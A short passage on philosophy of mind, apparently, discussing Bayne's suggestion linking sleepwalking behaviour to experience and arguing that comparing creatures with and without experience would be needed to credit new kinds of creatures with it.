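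Bayne offers his suggestion only as a possibility, and it can't by itself give us a reason to credit a new kind of creature with experience. To establish it, we would need to compare creatures that can have experiences with creatures that can't, and see whether only the first group could behave as sleepwalkers do. We know from reports that people belong in the first group, but we are still trying to find out whether most other creatures that behave in complicated ways do too.
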